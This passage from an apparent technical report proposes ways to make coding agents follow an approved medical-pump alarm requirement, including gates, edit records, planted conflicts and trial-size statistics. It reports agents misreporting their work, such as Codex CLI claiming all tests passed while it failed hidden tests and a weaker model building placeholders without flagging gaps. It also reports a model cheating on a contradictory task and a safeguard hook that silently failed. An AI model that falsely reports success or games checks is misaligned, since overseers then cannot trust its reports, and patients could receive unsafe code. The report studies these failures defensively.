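The two authors may also misread the requirement in the same way. ALM-7 requires an alarm within 10 seconds of a blockage, but it isn't obvious when the software should start counting. After the line closes, the pressure may take eight seconds to reach a level that the pump can detect. If both the module's author and the test's author start counting at that point, an alarm 10 seconds later passes the test, even though the patient's line closed 18 seconds earlier.

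Two sessions with the same model are especially likely to agree on such a reading because they share training. Mughal and Bilal similarly argue that separate implementations are most convincing as a reference when different people developed them and least convincing when one model wrote them all. Using a different model should help, but different models can also fail on the same problem. In Ma and Eistv's study, all five models failed on one of the ten bugs. That bug involved choosing a number type by counting decimal digits, and the requirement was vague about the thresholds.

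Vagueness may not have been the cause, though, because every model perfectly handled another requirement with the same ambiguity rating. Across the ten bugs, ambiguity did not predict accuracy, although ten is too few to rule out a connection.

A vague requirement is also a poor reason to show the test author the code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with vaguer descriptions from an earlier study by other researchers. Tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the original description and the code. But those were basic programming exercises, in which a model can often guess the missing words. A model can't settle the starting moment for ALM-7 by guessing, because it is a clinical decision.

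Before writing any tests, the test author can instead list every point on which the requirement allows two expected results. For example, whoever owns ALM-7 should decide whether the clock starts when the line closes or when the pressure passes the threshold. The answer belongs in the requirement, where both authors will read it, and not just in the test.

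## How can a team enforce and measure adherence to the specification?

Adding the starting moment to ALM-7 helps only if the agent implements the new text. The six checks proposed below are meant to make that more likely. Each adapts a practice from the avionics or medical device standards, but nobody appears to have tested the whole set on coding agents.

| Proposed check | Practice behind it | Failure it should catch on the pump |
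|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the approved requirement and its version as an instruction | Baselines | The agent never opens ALM-7, or opens an old draft |
| State which source prevails for each kind of fact | DO-178C's order of work, in which code has to satisfy requirements | The agent reads both numbers and keeps the 30 |
| Withhold the old code where the task allows | Requirements-based development and testing in DO-178C | The agent copies the timer that restarts when the pressure dips |
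| Have the agent declare the requirements behind each edit | Trace links | The agent builds to an outdated version of ALM-7 |
| Stop the agent at a conflict and file a problem report | Problem resolution in IEC 62304 | The agent picks one number and nobody learns about the other |
| Send unexplained behaviour to review | Structural coverage analysis and derived requirements in DO-178C | The old service mode gets into the new pump unnoticed |

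### What the agent receives

To supply ALM-7 as an instruction, the team would put its full text, its version number and the commit the board approved in the task. A script can copy all three from the baseline, so this takes little work. The best evidence for this approach comes from simulated office work, where Lee and colleagues found that agents broke a rule far less often when it was in the user's request than when it was in a document.

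The task should contain only the current text, not the discussion that led to it. *SpecPath* kept the repository and the final requirements the same and varied the history of requests behind them. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent had succeeded with the final requirements alone, it failed with at least one other history. Some of these failures may come from ordinary variation between runs, since each case gave the agent several chances to fail.

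The evidence conflicts on whether agents follow an instruction less reliably as a session goes on. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents tended to follow a trivial rule less often as they wrote more code. Mohammadi and colleagues found no such decline. They stated sixteen rules once and then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, and in seven trials it followed every rule throughout. Repeating ALM-7 is an easy precaution either way. A hook, which is a small script that the agent software runs at fixed points in a session, can repeat it before each edit and check whether the board has approved a newer version.

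The instruction file would contain the precedence rules for each kind of fact. Xu and Wu's test of one such sentence shows that agents can follow this kind of instruction. The rules take only a few lines, but people have to agree on them, and the agent may still misclassify a fact.

A new rule can also clash with one already in the file. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a 278-word rules file and scored their work with hidden tests. One rule required them to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, and another required them to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Dhuri had not planned the clash, and the tests reflect one reading of which rule should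 take precedence. A pump team could make that choice itself by stating that nothing else in the file overrides an approved requirement.

### When the agent can do without the old code

If the agent never sees the old alarm module, it can't copy the 30 or the restarting timer. For a new module written from requirements, the team could supply ALM-7, the interface and the sensor code, and leave the old module out of the workspace. As with a separate test author, someone has to write the interface down first.

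Withholding old code also removes good examples. In the web tasks by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 9.0 points higher with secure neighbouring applications than with none, and about 3.5 points lower with insecure ones. A team that hid neighbouring applications of unknown quality from that agent might have lost more than it gained. Hiding them from GLM 5.3 might have helped, because insecure applications lowered its success rate by 4.5 points and secure ones raised it by only 1.4.

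Many tasks don't allow the team to withhold the existing code. Sun and colleagues did not test their C and C++ tasks without related code, because the missing functions depended on the code around them. An agent also can't port a module it has never seen. If the team does withhold the module, the repeat alarm will disappear unless somebody has written it down. The team could find such losses by running both modules on the same simulated inputs and having a person look at each difference.

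### What the agent declares

Before each edit, the agent would record which requirement it relies on. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a record of this kind, which they call an edit intent. It names the file and its version, the facts that the edit needs, the versions of those facts, and the proposed change. They have used the format in a simulator but not yet with real agents. An entry for the pump might look like this:

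| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Write the blockage alarm for the new module |
| Requirement | ALM-7, version 3 |
| Text relied on | "The blockage alarm shall sound within 10 seconds" |
| Behaviour copied from the old module | The timer restarts when the pressure dips |
| Requirement for the copied behaviour | None |

A program can reject the edit if the board has since approved version 4. It can also check the quotation against the specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), when a model attributes a test failure to an error in the test, it must quote a sentence from the specification, and the benchmark discards the verdict unless the specification contains that sentence word for word. The same check would stop an agent from citing a requirement it had paraphrased into something easier to meet.

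Neither check can show that the code does what the quotation requires, or that the agent has listed everything it copied. Asking more insistently may not help. When Wang and Zhang had an agent check its work against a list of every requirement, its success rate was 44.25%, the same as without this step. When they instead asked the agent to review its plan for mistakes before coding, the rate was 44.2%.

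Their own method, SATISFIX, did better by asking the agent to advise fictional maintainers on revising the task. It raised the average cost per task from $0.64 to $0.90 with GPT-5.6-Luna, and lowered it by 14% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which took fewer steps. A pump team could ask for this advice honestly, because the board does consider change requests. In this version, which nobody seems to have tried, the agent would list each point on which it thinks ALM-7 should change, and the team would forward the good suggestions to the board.

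### Stopping at a conflict

After finding 10 in ALM-7 and 30 in the old function, the agent would stop work on the alarm and draft a problem report. The report would list the requirement and its version, the location of the old code, both values, and anything in the repository that explains the difference. A person would then take the report through the company's usual problem resolution process.

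In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 was far less likely to cheat when it had a way to hand over a contradictory task. But the agent has to notice the conflict, and some models rarely stop even when they lack information they need. A separate check before the agent starts would depend less on the agent noticing. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a task with its tests in advance and tries to prove that they conflict. It was tried on 22 cases from Python projects, found by searching for reports of faulty tests. It identified conflicts in nine, eight of them with a proof that a program can check. It found no conflict in one case and reached no conclusion in the other twelve.

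False alarms are the main drawback. The models that Ulfat and colleagues tested reported conflicts in 6% to 39% of the cases that the researchers had not altered. At those rates, an agent checking 50 requirements against code that meets them would stop unnecessarily between 3 and 20 times, and people would soon start dismissing its reports. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms. The team could let the agent build to the approved requirement while the report is open, and make it stop only if the requirement contradicts itself or the change could harm someone.

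### What goes to a person

Some behaviour in the new module will have no corresponding requirement. The team can find it in the "None" entries in the edit records, the code that requirements-based tests never run, and the differences between the old and new modules in simulation. For each item, a reviewer would either write a requirement, have the agent remove the behaviour, or pass the question to the safety engineers.

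This check probably takes the most work of the six, because a person has to think about every item. Avionics companies have done similar work for decades, but no experiment has measured how well it works on code from agents. It fails if the list gets so long that reviewers approve items without understanding them. Sorting the list by possible harm to the patient would at least put the restarting timer near the top.

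### Written rules and automatic gates

Rules of precedence are written instructions, so they work only if the agent follows them. A gate blocks a change regardless of what the agent intended. It can be a hook that runs during the session or a build check on the finished change.

Most written rules are hard to turn into automated checks. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 possible instructions from real instruction files and tried to write scripts to check them against commits. Only 6,552 were explicit, called for a concrete action and seemed likely to leave evidence in the files. "Run the linter", for example, leaves none. They obtained an accepted script for 4,123, or 28% of the original total. A rule about which source prevails would be hard to check this way because applying it takes judgement, unlike a requirement that an alarm sound within 10 seconds, which can be tested in a simulator.

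Fawcett compared written rules with gates while developing Rebuild Dossier, a tool that records an old web application's interfaces and tests so that an agent can rebuild it. The written instructions told the agent to work on one failing test at a time. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet built only the two pages that had tests. Claude Haiku, a weaker model, built placeholders for all eight pages and reported no ambiguities. Fawcett concluded that written instructions alone do not enforce a rule, and added a hook to block any page without a test.

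The hook did not work. Fawcett explained in an October 2026 correction notice that the hook's script crashed every time the agent software called it. The software treated the crash as a minor error and let the edit go ahead. No released version enforced the rule until 22 September 2026, and every block described in the report came from a different hook in the test setup. Fawcett withdrew the claim of mechanical enforcement in the notice, but it is still in the report's title.

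The finding that Haiku violated the written rule still holds, although the records don't show how many trials each model had. The evidence that a gate would have changed anything is weaker. In the largest comparison, with 19 forbidden pages, no agent tried to write one in any of six runs, whether or not the test setup's hook was active. When Fawcett told an agent to attempt four forbidden writes, the hook blocked two of them. So a gate on the pump is worth having, but installing one doesn't guarantee that it works.

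### Testing the gate itself

A crashed hook is easy to miss because the agent still finishes normally and the log shows no violations, just as when a working hook has nothing to block. Fawcett addressed part of this problem with a heartbeat, a small file that records when a hook last ran and how many times it has run. In three later trials the file never appeared, so the hook had not run.

A heartbeat can't prove that a rule is in force, though. In Rebuild Dossier, the hook that ran the tests wrote the heartbeat file, but a different hook was supposed to block the forbidden pages, so the heartbeat could look healthy while the blocking hook crashed. In three applications, the list of forbidden pages was also wrongly empty, because the tool counted a page as tested even if its test couldn't detect a fault, so even a working hook would have had nothing to block.

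A setup error also kept Dhuri from comparing how well a rules file alone and a gate prevent agents from making forbidden requests. The run script left the gate on in most of the runs meant to test the rules file alone. Agents made forbidden requests in only 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked them all.

Before relying on a gate for the alarm module, the pump team could run a short test of its own:

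1. Submit a module that waits 30 seconds, which the gate must reject.
2. Submit a module that meets ALM-7, which it must accept.
3. Make the checking script crash, and confirm that the change stays blocked.
4. Give the gate an empty list of requirements, and confirm that it reports an error.
5. Repeat all of this after any update to the gate, its settings or the agent software.

Repeating the test costs a few minutes of computer time, and it has the same purpose as requalifying an aviation tool after a change.

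### Planting conflicts on purpose

A working gate shows only that certain bad changes can't get through. To find out how often its agents follow the specification in the first place, a team could plant conflicts in test projects. Each project would contain a small working program, an approved requirement and a request for a change. The team would vary three things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
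| Which source is binding | The requirement, the existing code, or no conflict at all |
| Which source has which value | 10 in the document and 30 in the code, or the reverse |
| Where the specification is | In the task, in the instruction file, or in a document that the agent has to open |

In some projects, the code should be binding, because otherwise an agent that blindly obeyed documents would get a perfect score. For example, an outdated description might say that alarm messages have two fields, while the code sends the three that a monitoring station expects. The projects without a conflict show how often the agent reports one that doesn't exist.

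A model might choose the shorter alarm time simply because it seems safer, so swapping the values shows whether it is following the specification. A comparison between places is fair only if the requirement means the same thing in each. Huang and colleagues reworded their rules to suit each place without changing what the rules required.

The team would record two results for every run: which source the new code follows, and whether the agent reports the conflict. When the requirement is binding, the combinations mean the following:

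| The new code follows | Conflict reported | Conflict not reported |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | The best result | The new alarm is on time, but nobody learns about the old pumps |
| The old code | A reviewer can still catch the late alarm | The late alarm may reach patients |
| Neither | The agent may have stopped for a good reason | The agent may have guessed, or never finished |

The "neither" row matters because an agent can avoid copying the old code and still not follow the requirement. In Xu and Wu's experiment, 5.7% of the choices made without their sentence matched neither the file nor the code. Voria and colleagues also warn that checking scripts written by a model tend to report success when they find nothing to check. A test for late alarms, for example, shouldn't pass if the agent never wrote an alarm.

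The team should check whether the new alarm is on time by running the module in a simulator, not by relying on the agent's own account. In 11 of its 36 steps with Dhuri's rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but the work failed more than half of the hidden tests. To measure whether the agent reported the conflict, the team should use its final reply. Xu and Wu had a second model read each reply without being told which condition it came from. For the pump, a report should count only if it names both the 10 and the 30.

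The planted conflicts need checking too. Before any agent saw their C and C++ task pairs, Sun and colleagues tested each pair with the original flaw and with the known correction, in both versions of the surrounding code. The pump team could run every project's hidden tests on one correct module and one faulty module. If both pass or both fail, the team can't use that project to measure adherence.

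### Changing the requirement from 10 to 7

An agent that writes 10 may not have taken the number from ALM-7. Ten seconds is a natural choice for an alarm, and the model may have seen it in other pumps' code. A paired test can distinguish these explanations. The team makes two fresh copies of the project and changes ALM-7 from 10 seconds to 7 in one of them. The copies are otherwise identical, including the old function, which still waits 30 seconds.

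| Alarm time with the limit at 10 | Alarm time with the limit at 7 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | The agent took the number from the requirement |
| 30 | 30 | The agent followed the old code |
| 10 | 10 | The 10 came from somewhere else, such as the model's memory |
| 5 | 5 | The agent left a safety margin, so the pair reveals little |

The last row arises because ALM-7 sets an upper limit, and an alarm after 5 seconds meets both versions. For the test, the team could specify an exact time instead. The team should again measure the time in the simulator, since a text search for "7" would also find the name ALM-7. The second copy should have no project history, because the history might contain the earlier limit.

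*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) used the same idea on programs that look up internet addresses. These programs can make replies harder to forge by varying the capital letters in each query and rejecting any reply that doesn't match exactly. When asked, 13 of the 14 models tested could describe this defence, but none of the 42 programs the models wrote used it until the researchers added a paragraph to the specification.

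With the new paragraph, the share of programs that failed the corresponding security check fell from 100% to 34%, while failures on a check that the paragraph did not mention stayed at 24%. This is strong evidence that the added text caused the improvement directly rather than by making the models more careful in general. Even with the requirement explicit, 13 of the 38 new programs lacked working protection. The pump team could use a similar control by leaving the low-battery alarm requirement, ALM-8, unchanged and confirming that the alarm's behaviour doesn't change either.

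Agents don't produce the same code every time, so some pairs will differ by chance. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran 30 groups of trials twice, the outcome changed in 4.8% of matched trials. The team could measure this variation on its own projects by including some pairs in which both copies have the 10-second limit.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent follows the binding source in every trial. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not show up in a small test. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

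p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The 39 trials in which agents always followed the written standard therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 7%. Mohammadi and colleagues give an upper limit of 9% because they calculated a two-sided interval. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, a team needs at least 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 in total.

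Wang and Zhang's unmodified agent cost $0.64 per task with GPT-5.6-Luna, so running 299 similar tasks would cost about $190. The harder part is building 299 different projects, and running one project 299 times is not a substitute.

Repeated runs on one project aren't independent because they share the same requirement, code and quirks. If an unusually clear comment beside the old function helps the agent in one run, it will probably help in the next. Later work may also build directly on earlier work. Dhuri's 11 false reports of success came from only four repositories, and later steps used code from earlier ones.

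Statisticians estimate how much information repeated runs add with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same project are no more alike than runs on different projects and 1 if they always agree. With N runs in total and m runs per project, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a team runs 30 projects ten times each and sees no failures in the 300 runs. If ρ is 0, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.0%. If ρ is 0.5, the runs count as about 55 independent trials and the limit is 5.3%. If ρ is 1, they count as 30 and the limit is 9.5%. The team can't estimate ρ from these results because every run had the same outcome, so the cautious approach is to count projects rather than runs.

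Two of the studies handled this well. Xu and Wu recorded 720 choices in each condition but calculated their margins of error by resampling the 40 projects. Voria and colleagues combined all the observations of each instruction into a single rate before comparing groups. That doesn't help with instructions that had little evidence, such as the about 26% that applied to only one commit and so could score only 0% or 100%.

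If one engineer writes all 299 projects from the same template, an agent that handles the template well may pass every one and still fail on the company's real code. The team could reduce this risk by planting conflicts in copies of its own past projects. The limit applies only to the model, agent software and instruction file used in the trials, so the team would have to repeat at least part of the test when any of them changes.
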